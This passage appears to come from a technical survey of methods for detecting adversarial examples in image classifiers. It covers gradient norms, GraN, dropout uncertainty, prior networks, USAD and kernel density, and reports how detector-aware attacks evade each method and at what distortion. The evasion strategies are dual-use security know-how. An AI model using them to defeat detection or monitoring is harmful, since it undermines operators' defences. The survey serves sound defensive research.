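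Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, came to gradient norms from the question of which images are easy to attack. If an attacker moves an image by a small distance ε in the worst direction, the loss ℓ rises by about ε times the norm of its gradient. If the label flips once the loss reaches a value ℓ₀, the distance needed is roughly

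ε ≈ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖

An image with a large gradient needs only a small change to be misclassified. Finlay and colleagues guessed that gradient-based attacks tend to move images into regions where the gradient is large, so a large gradient norm could reveal that an image had already been attacked.

The detector used the gradient of the model's outputs with respect to the image, because the loss is not available at run time. It flagged an image when the gradient's norm exceeded a threshold set to give a false positive rate of about 5%. The test used CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly, and each attack changed them until the classifier mislabelled them.

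| Images | Flagged | Median L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | none |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Detector-aware Carlini-Wagner | 22% | 0.81 |

The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's labels and no gradients. Since the detector caught all of its images, the large gradients probably come from where the attacks end, close to the decision boundary, rather than how they got there. All three blind attacks in this test stopped near the boundary, where large gradients make the images easier to detect. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, their gradients also shrink at high confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the confidence c is c(1 − c) times the gradient of the logit margin, and c(1 − c) falls from 0.25 at the boundary to 0.0005 at a confidence of 0.9995. Finlay and colleagues did not report a blind attack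 that continued after the predicted label changed.

Their detector-aware attack, which did take the gradient into account, evaded detection 78% of the time but changed the image more. Its median distortion was 0.81, about 2.4 times the 0.34 of the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Spread evenly over the image, the change rose from about 1.6 to 3.7 brightness levels out of 255 per value. Finlay and colleagues describe the median as rising from 0.31, but that is the figure for PGD.

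The detector may be even weaker than this result suggests. The attack penalised the gradient of the loss, while the detector measured a related quantity, the gradient of the outputs. An attack that penalised the detector's score directly might have evaded it more often or with less distortion.

### GraN

A single norm from one layer is close to a restatement of confidence. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, use a norm from every layer and compute the loss on a blurred copy of the image. Their detector works in five steps:

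1. The classifier runs on the image x and returns a label ŷ.
2. The detector blurs x slightly with a Gaussian filter, and the classifier runs again on the blurred image x̃.
3. The detector computes the loss of the new output F(x̃) against the original label ŷ, and a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to all the weights.
4. It replaces the gradient of each layer by its L1 norm, so that a network with n layers gives n numbers.
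5. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability, estimates how likely it is that the classifier got x wrong.

The blur changes what the gradient measures. In the last layer the norm is now

2(1 − F(x̃)_ŷ) · ‖h(x̃)‖₁

where F(x̃)_ŷ is the probability that the network gives to its original answer after the blur. Suppose that an attack reaches a confidence of 0.9995, but that the blur removes enough of the added pattern to reduce this to 0.05. With an activation norm of 20, the gradient norm rises from 0.02 to 38. GraN can therefore catch a confident attack if its effect does not survive the blur. It then works partly like detectors that compare a network's predictions before and after a change to the image. Lust and Condurache found that the blur improved the results but was not essential.

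They compared GraN with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses distances between hidden activations and which a later section explains. For each dataset and each type of attack, they trained both detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. They also tested natural mistakes, and images with random noise of which the classifier got half wrong. The AUROCs on the two harder datasets were:

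| Cause of the error | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, GraN | SVHN, LID | SVHN, GraN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9920 | 0.9882 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 0.8224 | 0.8470 | 0.8726 | 0.9194 |
| BIM, continued | 1.0000 | 0.9974 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| JSMA | 0.9881 | 0.9942 | 0.9776 | 0.9907 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9920 | 0.9990 | 0.9734 | 0.9991 |
| Natural mistakes | 0.8725 | 0.8930 | 0.8349 | 0.9186 |
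| Random noise | 0.8174 | 0.8921 | 0.8081 | 0.8775 |

Outside MNIST, GraN did better in five of the seven tests on each dataset. The differences on attacks are mostly small, and the clearest gains are on mistakes that no attacker caused. On MNIST, GraN did worse in all seven tests, scoring 0.9203 against 0.9987 on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lust and Condurache suggest that the MNIST network relies on a few features, which an attack can change completely. In a network for more complex images, they suggest, other features remain that conflict with the wrong label and raise the gradient.

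The AUROC on the continued version of BIM is high even though such attacks often lower the gradient norm. The blur may be one reason. Another possible reason is that Lust and Condurache fitted a new logistic regression for each attack. The regression can give a layer's norm a positive or negative weight, so it could learn to flag large gradients for one attack and unusually small ones for another. A deployed detector has to use the same weights for every attack, and fitting each attack separately doesn't show how well a single set would do.

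The weaker result when BIM stops as soon as the predicted class changes is harder to explain, since an image just past the decision boundary should have a large gradient. A coarse last step may carry some images well beyond the boundary. That would be consistent with the much better result on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal change, but Lust and Condurache did not report the confidence of the attacked images, which would help test this explanation.

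GraN's main advantage over LID is that it needs less memory and computing time. For CIFAR-10, LID has to store 100 training images and its logistic regression, a total of 307,266 numbers, while GraN needs only 35. GraN took 0.5% of LID's computing time, and Lust and Condurache estimated that it would still take less than half if LID stored the activations of its comparison images instead of recomputing them. GraN still needs two forward passes and a backward pass, so it takes several times as much computation as classifying the image.

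All of GraN's tests with adversarial examples used blind attacks. The clean group in those tests contained only images that the classifier labelled correctly, which makes the separation easier. In use, GraN would also flag many unattacked images that the classifier gets wrong. These flags are helpful if the aim is to reject wrong answers, but they are false alarms if the aim is to find attackers.

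### Gradient directions

The network's confidence affects the length of the gradient much more than its direction. When the network is confident, the gradient for the predicted label may be tiny, but it still has a direction unless it is exactly zero. Two groups have built detectors that compare gradient directions.

Dhaliwal and Shintre started from influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the loss on a test input would change if a particular training example had counted for more. The exact calculation requires the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives. They left the matrix out and took the product of the two weight gradients, which they call gradient similarity:

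GS(x*, x) = ‖g(x*)‖₂ · ‖g(x)‖₂ · cos α

Here x* is a training image, x is the input, g is the weight gradient of the loss and α is the angle between the two gradients. On 1,000 MNIST training images, multiplying by the inverse matrix hardly changed the direction of the gradients, so the shortcut was reasonable there.

For each input, Dhaliwal and Shintre took the highest cosine between its gradient and those of the training images. This should be high if at least one training image would change the weights in nearly the same direction as the input. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, the continued version of BIM raised the gradient norm in only 2% of cases but lowered the highest cosine in 64%. The other five attacks on those classes lowered the highest cosine in 69% to 87% of cases.

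In the last layer, this cosine is closely related to the similarity between hidden activations. The weight gradient in that layer is the product of the logit gradient and the activations h, so the cosine between two weight gradients is the cosine between the logit gradients times the cosine between the activations. With two classes, the cosine between the logit gradients is always 1 or −1, so the result depends only on the activations and the class. The last-layer part of the score resembles a measure of distance from the training data, though the earlier layers add more information.

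Dhaliwal and Shintre used the cosines with a fixed set of training images as the features of a logistic regression. Against blind attacks, its AUROC was at least 0.99 on both image datasets. When they trained it on five attacks and tested it on the sixth, its accuracy was at least 97%, except on MNIST with the continued version of BIM left out of training, where it was 78%.

The detector-aware tests used a simpler detector, with one threshold on the norm and another on the highest cosine. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.96 on MNIST but only between 0.50 and 0.59 on the two CIFAR-10 classes, which is close to chance. The blind tests used a different detector, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop in performance.

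The detector-aware attacks also changed the images more. On the CIFAR-10 classes, the mean L2 distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 2.01 to between 4.47 and 5.47. On MNIST, the largest mean distortion was 10.99, or about 100 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over every pixel. Dhaliwal and Shintre take the MNIST result as evidence that statistical detectors can resist an informed attacker. The CIFAR-10 result is a strong reason to doubt this, particularly as they had simplified that task to two classes. They suggest they may have compared the images with too few training examples because their computing power was limited.

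*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) uses input gradients instead. Its detector compares three images: the input, a copy with at most three pixels randomly changed, and the most similar reference image from the predicted class. For each of the four most probable classes, it takes a small FGSM step from each image and records the direction in which the last hidden layer and the logits move. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a confident prediction does not shrink the step.

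The three directions should be similar on a clean image, because the random change has little effect and the reference image lies in the same region. They should differ on an attacked image, because the image comes from another class and small changes alter its gradient more. The detector measures the angles between the directions and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

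Against five blind attacks, the average AUROC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM alone and tested it on the other four attacks, most of the AUROCs stayed above 0.9. The lowest was 0.837, for the Carlini-Wagner attack on one of the two ImageNet networks. Testing on attacks left out of training gives better evidence than fitting the detector separately to each attack, because an operator can't know in advance which attack will come.

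Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and attacked 1,000 ImageNet images. When the detector used the four most probable classes, its AUROC fell to 0.641 and 0.625 under two settings of the attack. A version of the detector that used only the predicted class had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.608. Having to evade the detector also made it harder to fool the classifier. The attack changed the label of 54% to 60% of the images with the four-class version, compared with 78% to 79% with a simpler detector that only measured how far the activations moved after a random change. Part of the fall in AUROC may come from larger pixel changes, because the detector-aware attack could change each pixel value by up to 10% of its range, compared with about 6% in the blind tests.

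## Monte Carlo dropout and other uncertainty estimates

Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to reduce overfitting. After training, the network normally uses all its units, so an image always gets the same prediction. In Monte Carlo dropout, the operator leaves dropout on and runs the image through the network T times, with a different random selection of units each time. The detector flags the image if the T predictions vary too much.

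The predictions should vary most near a decision boundary. Suppose that switching off random units shifts the logit margin by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 2. The clean image in the earlier three-logit example has a margin of 7, so its label flips in about 0.02% of the passes. The attack that stops at the boundary has a margin of 0.1, and its label flips in about 48% of the passes. The attack that continues past it has a margin of 8, and its label flips in about 0.003%.

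If the random shift were equally large for every image, dropout would catch only attacks that a threshold on the margin also catches. Dropout adds information only if the size of the shift differs between images, for example because the label of an attacked image depends on fewer units.

### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the weights, p(ω), and uses the training data D to turn it into a posterior distribution, p(ω|D), which favours weights that fit the data. The model's prediction is its average output over this posterior. All plausible weights give similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but their predictions can differ elsewhere.

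This kind of uncertainty differs from distance to the training data. Feinman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a distribution over functions instead of weights. Two test points in their example are equally far from the nearest training point, but the model is much less certain about one than about the other.

The posterior of a large network is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω), chosen to maximise

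L = ∫ q(ω) log p(D|ω) dω − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. Maximising L also minimises the KL divergence from q to the true posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximates this procedure. In each layer, q multiplies a matrix M of learned weights by a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones:

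W = M · diag(z)

A zero in z switches off one unit. Each pass with dropout on therefore uses one random draw from q, and the average of many passes approximates the average over the posterior. The approximation is crude. Practitioners often fix the dropout rate in advance, so it need not match how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

### Variance, predictive entropy and mutual information

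Let pₜⱼ be the probability of class j in pass t, and p̄ⱼ its average over the T passes. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance, added up over the classes:

U = Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ (pₜⱼ − p̄ⱼ)² = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜⱼ² − Σⱼ p̄ⱼ²

Feinman and colleagues use the mean over the classes instead of the sum, which ranks images in the same order. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

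H(p̄) = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ

The mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Mutual information estimates how much the true label of the image would reveal about the weights. If all plausible weights already give the same prediction, the label would reveal nothing about which of them are right.

Three cases with two classes and two passes show how the measures differ:

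| First pass | Second pass | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first case, both passes split the probability between classes, as they might for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The uncertainty comes from the image, and more training data would not remove it. In the second case, each pass gives a high probability to a different class, so the uncertainty comes from the model. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, but variance and mutual information are high only in the second.

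In the third case, a confident attack evades detection because all three measures are low, as when the wrong class gets 99% in every pass. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes, which is never negative. An attack that pushes one probability towards 1 lowers predictive entropy, which also limits mutual information.

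Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed how variance and mutual information are related. The logarithm has the series

log p = (p − 1) − (p − 1)²/2 + …

With only the first term, the entropy of a prediction becomes

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ ≈ Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

Substituting this into the mutual information gives

I ≈ (1 − Σⱼ p̄ⱼ²) − (1/T) Σₜ (1 − Σⱼ pₜⱼ²) = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜⱼ² − Σⱼ p̄ⱼ² = U

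The variance is thus the leading term of the mutual information, and Smith and Gal suggest this is why the variance worked in earlier studies.

The gap between variance and mutual information depends on the predictions. For passes of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), both measures are 0.020. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03), the variance is 0.0002 and the mutual information is 0.0027, about 13 times as much. This is because the later terms of the series are large when a probability is close to zero. Mutual information therefore gives more weight to small disagreements between confident passes, which could matter for attacks that produce confident predictions.

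Smith and Gal tested whether the measures can distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one by blending 3,000 pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. The first method averages the pixels, which gives an image unlike any real digit. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Averaging these numbers across the two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives something more like a plausible digit between the two classes. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, whereas mutual information was clearly higher for the pixel averages. A detector based on entropy would therefore raise false alarms on ambiguous but genuine digits.

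### Blind attacks at the boundary and beyond it

Feinman and colleagues used the variance over 50 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the last layers of their networks. For each attacked image, they checked whether its uncertainty was higher than that of its original, and whether it was higher than that of a copy with an equally large random change. The table gives the share of images for which it was:

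| Attack | MNIST, against original | MNIST, against random change | CIFAR-10, against original | CIFAR-10, against random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM, continued | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

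On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 92.9% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but for only 4.0% of the BIM examples when the attack ran far past the decision boundary. Dhaliwal and Shintre found the same pattern for gradient norms, and the simple model of a shifting margin predicts it. On MNIST, uncertainty was no higher for most images from the continued attack than for their randomly changed copies.

These percentages are not detection rates, because a detector doesn't have the original image for comparison. It has to compare the attacked image's uncertainty with a single threshold used for all images. If uncertainty varies widely among clean images, an attacked image's uncertainty may be higher than its original's and still be within the clean range. Feinman and colleagues also paired the variance with a score for the density of nearby training data, which the next section explains.

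Carlini and Wagner tested the variance on its own as a detector, with 30 passes, and found that using more than 20 made little difference. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. Against blind attacks with the stronger L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found the better result on CIFAR-10 surprising, since most other detectors they tested did worse there than on MNIST. They don't give a false positive rate alongside these two figures.

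### The detector-aware test

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first detector-aware attack. They traced the failure to a poorly chosen objective and improved the attack, which then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked far stronger than it is.

Evading detection required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68. Spread evenly over the image, that is a rise from about 19 to 34 brightness levels per pixel, out of 255. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose about fivefold to 1.1, or about 5 levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner judged the MNIST changes nearly noticeable and the CIFAR-10 changes still invisible.

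They call 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the ten detectors in their study required, but they report 3.81 for the density score on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, no other detector in the study raised the required distortion by close to a factor of five.

An image that evades the detector has to get the same wrong label whichever units dropout switches off, so it has to fool many slightly different networks at once. Carlini and Wagner compare this with making an adversarial example for one network that also fools another, which is known to be harder. When they made evasive MNIST images with one network and tested them on another trained on different data, 90% still succeeded. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%.

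They called dropout the only defence in their study that was "not completely broken" and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. Even so, an informed attacker could nearly always evade the detector on CIFAR-10 with a change nobody would see.

### Entropy and mutual information on cats and dogs

Smith and Gal also compared the measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet classifier trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with dropout and a new layer, and made 20 passes per image. Because only the end of the network was random, an operator could compute the earlier layers once per image and repeat only the last step. This takes much less computation than 20 full passes, but it can't measure uncertainty about the earlier weights.

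The blind attacks were FGSM, BIM and MIM, a version of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. The clean group included images with random noise. The distortion in the table is the L-infinity limit, presumably in brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | Distortion | AUROC of entropy, dropout off | AUROC of entropy, dropout on | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
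| MIM | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGSM | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| FGSM | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |

For BIM at distortion 5, the AUROC was 0.07 for the predictive entropy under dropout and 0.73 for mutual information. An attacked image almost always had lower entropy than a clean one, but its passes usually disagreed more. This can happen if the passes give similar but uncertain predictions for the clean images. For example, if two passes both give a clean image class probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), but give an attacked image (0.99, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.10), the clean image has an entropy of 0.50 and a mutual information of 0, while the attacked image has 0.21 and 0.022.

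Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful AUROC. However, an AUROC of 0.07 becomes 0.93 if the detector flags low entropy instead of high entropy. Against BIM and MIM, this reversed detector would have done considerably better than mutual information, but it would probably miss attacks that stop at the decision boundary, where entropy is high. A measure that responds in the same direction to both kinds of attack would be more useful, even with a lower AUROC. On this dataset, an AUROC of 0.73 is still modest for a blind attack.

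The FGSM results are close to chance. FGSM changed the label of only about 56% of the images at distortion 5. Smith and Gal suspect that this low success rate is related to the poor detection, but they left the question open. Including the failed attacks did not lower the AUROC of mutual information, which fell from 0.557 to 0.497 when they were excluded.

They also concluded that dropout makes networks harder to attack. The results on cats and dogs don't support this, since BIM at distortion 5 changed the label in 90% of cases with dropout on and 76% with it off. The dropout network was also less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because the dropout rate was high and only some of the features in the last layers mattered for the task.

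### Confident holes and ensembles

Smith and Gal trained an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit into two numbers to see where dropout uncertainty is high and low. Every point on a plane then corresponds to an image, so they could map the classifier's uncertainty over the plane.

Mutual information was low near the training digits and mostly rose away from them, as it should. But the map also had holes far from any training digit, where the network was confident. The images there were essentially nonsense, yet the network labelled one a 2 with high confidence. An attack that searches for confident predictions can end up in such a region, and repeated dropout passes would not detect it.

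Smith and Gal trace the holes to variational inference. The KL divergence that it minimises is

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(ω) log (q(ω)/p(ω|D)) dω

If q gives weight to a region where the posterior is close to zero, the ratio and the penalty are very large. If q gives no weight to a region where the posterior is high, the integrand there is zero and the omission adds almost no direct penalty. The posterior of a neural network can have many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. A simple q tends to concentrate on one peak, so all its draws are variants of the same solution. These draws can agree on inputs where a different solution would give another answer.

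Smith and Gal separately trained an ensemble of dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled all their passes. If the networks settle on different solutions, a hole in one, where it is wrongly confident, is unlikely to be a hole in all the others, so their predictions there should disagree. Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes.

The map is the only evidence for ensembles, because Smith and Gal did not measure how well ensembles detect attacks. An ensemble would represent the posterior accurately only if the posterior's peaks were about equally probable and training reached each of them about equally often. Training and running several networks also multiplies the computation required.

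Replacing dropout with another Bayesian approximation doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* that small input changes can undermine the predictive uncertainty of a Bayesian network trained by variational inference.

Minimum-uncertainty sampling is a modification that takes less compute. The detector sets the dropout probabilities so that the passes vary as little as possible, instead of using one rate for all units. This is meant to remove the variation that dropout causes on ordinary images, which could hide the variation due to an attack.

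### Prior networks

Dropout provides no direct way to specify which inputs should produce high uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to output high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A prior network outputs the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, as in Lu and colleagues' work on CLIP. Dividing each parameter by the sum of all K gives the probability of that class, and a large sum means that the distribution is concentrated on a narrow range of class probabilities.

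A single pass gives a whole distribution over predictions, so the mutual information has an exact formula and needs no sampling. With two classes, it separates the same situations as in the two-pass examples:

| α | Predicted probabilities | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| (100, 100) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.19 |

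The second network output corresponds to a familiar but ambiguous image. The third makes every set of probabilities equally plausible, which is the right output for an image unlike anything in the training data.

Malinin and Gales trained their networks to give narrow distributions for CIFAR-10 images and the flat distribution of the third row for images from CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10. They trained a second version to give flat distributions for FGSM examples. For comparison, they tested an ordinary network using predictive entropy, and the same network using Monte Carlo dropout and mutual information.

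They counted an attack as successful only if it both changed the label and escaped detection. They set the threshold so that this joint success rate equalled the share of clean images that the detector wrongly rejected. With ten steps of BIM or MIM, the highest rates for blind attacks were:

- More than 90% against the ordinary network and against Monte Carlo dropout.
- 80% against the prior network trained without attacks.
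- 15% against the prior network trained with FGSM examples.

The result for dropout is far worse than the 95% detection rate that Carlini and Wagner found on the same dataset. The kind of attack probably explains most of the difference, because the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop near the decision boundary, while BIM and MIM can continue well past it. A joint success rate above 50% means that uncertainty was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, as it was for the photographs of cats and dogs.

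Malinin and Gales suggest, but do not test, flagging an image if its uncertainty is unusually high or unusually low. Such a detector could catch attacks that push uncertainty above or below the normal range, but it needs two thresholds, and an attacker who knows them can aim for values in between.

When attacks made on one network were tried on another trained from a different random initialization, their joint success rates were low against all four detectors, including dropout. Networks apparently tend not to share the confident regions that attacks find, which is consistent with Smith and Gal's argument for ensembles.

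In the detector-aware tests, Malinin and Gales tried to change the label while keeping the whole output distribution as typical as before. Almost every attack on the ordinary network produced the intended wrong label. Dropout resisted the attacks somewhat better. Against the two prior networks, only 45% and 40% of the attacks produced the intended label, and they took many more steps. The AUROC fell by only about 0.1. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 40, presumably out of 255, which is a large change.

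These figures may make the prior networks look safer than they are. The success rates count only attacks that produced the attacker's intended label, although any wrong label would be a problem for the system's operator. The attacks also ran for at most 100 steps, and Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against dropout shows that an attack may fail only because it is weak. Malinin and Gales conclude that attacks "are not a great security concern" if the detector uses suitable measures of uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the success rates of 40% and 45% in their own tests. They also call for tests with stronger attacks.

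### USAD

All the detectors so far in this section judge one image at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a batch of images contains attacks. It compares the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer on the batch with those on a reference set of clean images. It uses two statistics to measure signs of uncertainty similar to those measured with dropout, but does not use dropout itself.

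The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the activations spread in the two sets. For a set of images, the spread is

V = 1 − (average similarity of two different images in the set)

where a Gaussian function of the distance between their activations measures the similarity. The statistic is the squared difference between the V of the batch and that of the reference set.

For the second statistic, the detector adds random noise to each image several times and measures how the activations vary between the noisy copies. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the randomness is in the input instead of the network. The detector then compares the patterns of variation in the batch with those in the reference set, and combines the two statistics using weights that account for their correlation.

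To set the threshold, USAD pools the batch and the reference set, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't cover harmless changes in the images, such as those caused by a new camera, which could also trigger an alarm.

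With ten attacked CIFAR-10 images per batch and pixel changes of up to 4/255, the shares of batches flagged were:

| Statistic | Blind PGD | Detector-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 19% |
| Variation under noise alone | 49% | 39% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% |

Each detector-aware attack targeted the statistic in its row. Variance discrepancy detected the blind attack perfectly but was nearly useless against the detector-aware one, while the noise statistic's performance fell less. The attack on USAD had to keep both statistics low at once, which was evidently harder. With 20 images per batch, USAD flagged 99.8% of the detector-aware batches.

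Detection rates for batches are not comparable with rates for single images. Suppose a detector flags 16% of adversarial images and 0.5% of clean ones. If its decisions on different images are independent, it will flag at least one image in about 82% of batches of ten adversarial images and in about 5% of batches of ten clean images. USAD's result against the informed attacker could therefore come from a weak signal in each image. Such a signal is easier to detect in larger batches, and the batch has to be larger when fewer of its images are adversarial.

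An attacker may be able to mix a few adversarial images with many clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with batches of 50 images under the blind attack. USAD flagged 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were. Variance discrepancy alone flagged 78% of the batches that were 80% clean, so adding the weaker noise statistic reduced the detection rate for those batches. Zhou and colleagues did not report mixed batches under the detector-aware attack in the same comparison.

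Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which of its images are adversarial. The statistics can be split into each image's contribution, which would help rank the images for inspection, but the 5% guarantee applies only to the batch. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that can trigger closer checks, including by detectors that judge each image separately.

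## Distance from the training data in hidden activations

Confidence, gradient norms and dropout can all miss an attack that produces a confident wrong answer. Another group of detectors compares the image with the training data. If attacks push images off the manifold of natural data, those images should lie unusually far from the training images.

Distance in pixels would reveal few adversarial examples, because two ordinary photographs of the same kind of object usually differ far more than an adversarial image differs from its original.

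The hidden activations have to change enough to alter the label. With the logits again written as Wh + b, suppose that class A leads class B by a margin m, and that w_A and w_B are the rows of W for the two classes. Class B can overtake class A only if the activations h move by at least

m / ‖w_A − w_B‖₂

If the margin is 7 and the weight difference has norm 2, the activations have to move by at least 3.5, however small the change in the pixels. Feinman and colleagues also expect deeper layers to straighten the curved surfaces on which the images of each class lie, which would make simple distances more meaningful in those layers.

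This minimum applies to the distance from the original image, which the detector doesn't have access to. The detector measures the distance from the training data, and an attack may have moved the activations among those of training images from the wrong class. Whether this happens depends on the attack and the network.

The operator also has to store information from the training set. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a layer of 512 activations, storing every activation takes 25.6 million numbers. Storing only one mean per class and a single covariance matrix takes about 136,000. The operator can also keep a small random sample of clean images, but this makes the score noisier.

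### Kernel density

The density score of Feinman and colleagues compares an image with the training images of the class that the network predicts. If φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and Xₜ is the set of training images with the predicted label t, the score is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ

Each training image of the class that the network predicts for x adds a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image's activations are near those of x. The detector flags x if the sum is low. If the network classifies an adversarial image of a cat as a dog, the detector compares it with training images of dogs, and the sum should be low unless its activations resemble those of a dog image.

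The bandwidth σ determines how near a training image has to be to count. Suppose that the predicted class has only two training images. Input A lies at distances 1 and 3 from them, and input B at distance 2 from both:

| Bandwidth σ | Density of A | Density of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0000002 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 1.904 | 1.922 |

With a small bandwidth σ, A looks far more normal than B because it has one close neighbour, and the nearest training image contributes almost the whole sum when σ is very small. B looks slightly more normal when σ is large. For very large σ, each term is roughly 1 − d²/σ², where d is the distance to a training image, so the score ranks images by their mean squared distance from the training images in the class. This gives the same ranking as distance from the class mean.

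Feinman and colleagues write that too small a bandwidth makes the density "spiky", with gaps between training images, and too large a bandwidth makes it too smooth. A common remedy is to choose the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable, which requires no attacked images. A larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth because it leaves fewer gaps.

To check the idea, they followed a few MNIST images through the steps of BIM. The density under the original class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. An attack that stops there leaves the image in a sparse region between two classes. If the attack continues, the density under the wrong class could keep rising until the image looks normal.

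On CIFAR-10, however, the density score did best on the version of BIM that continued after the predicted class flipped. This version lowered the density in 98.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% when BIM stopped at the flip, but it hardly ever raised dropout uncertainty. This may be because the continued attack moves the activations past those of the wrong class's training images, into a region where the network is confident but the data are sparse. The size of the change to the images doesn't explain the pattern on its own, since FGSM changed them more but lowered the density in only 70.1% of cases.

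A detector that thresholds density needs attacked images only to choose the threshold. The AUROCs that Feinman and colleagues reported come from a second detector, a logistic regression on density and dropout variance, which they trained on examples of every attack in the test. Its overall AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, with both clean and noisy images counted as negatives. They had criticised an earlier detector for learning from generated attacks, because nobody knows how well such a set covers future attacks. The same objection applies to their regression, although it has less room to overfit because it has only two inputs.

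### Tests of the density score

Carlini and Wagner found that the score detected blind attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the attack raised the density 80% of the time.

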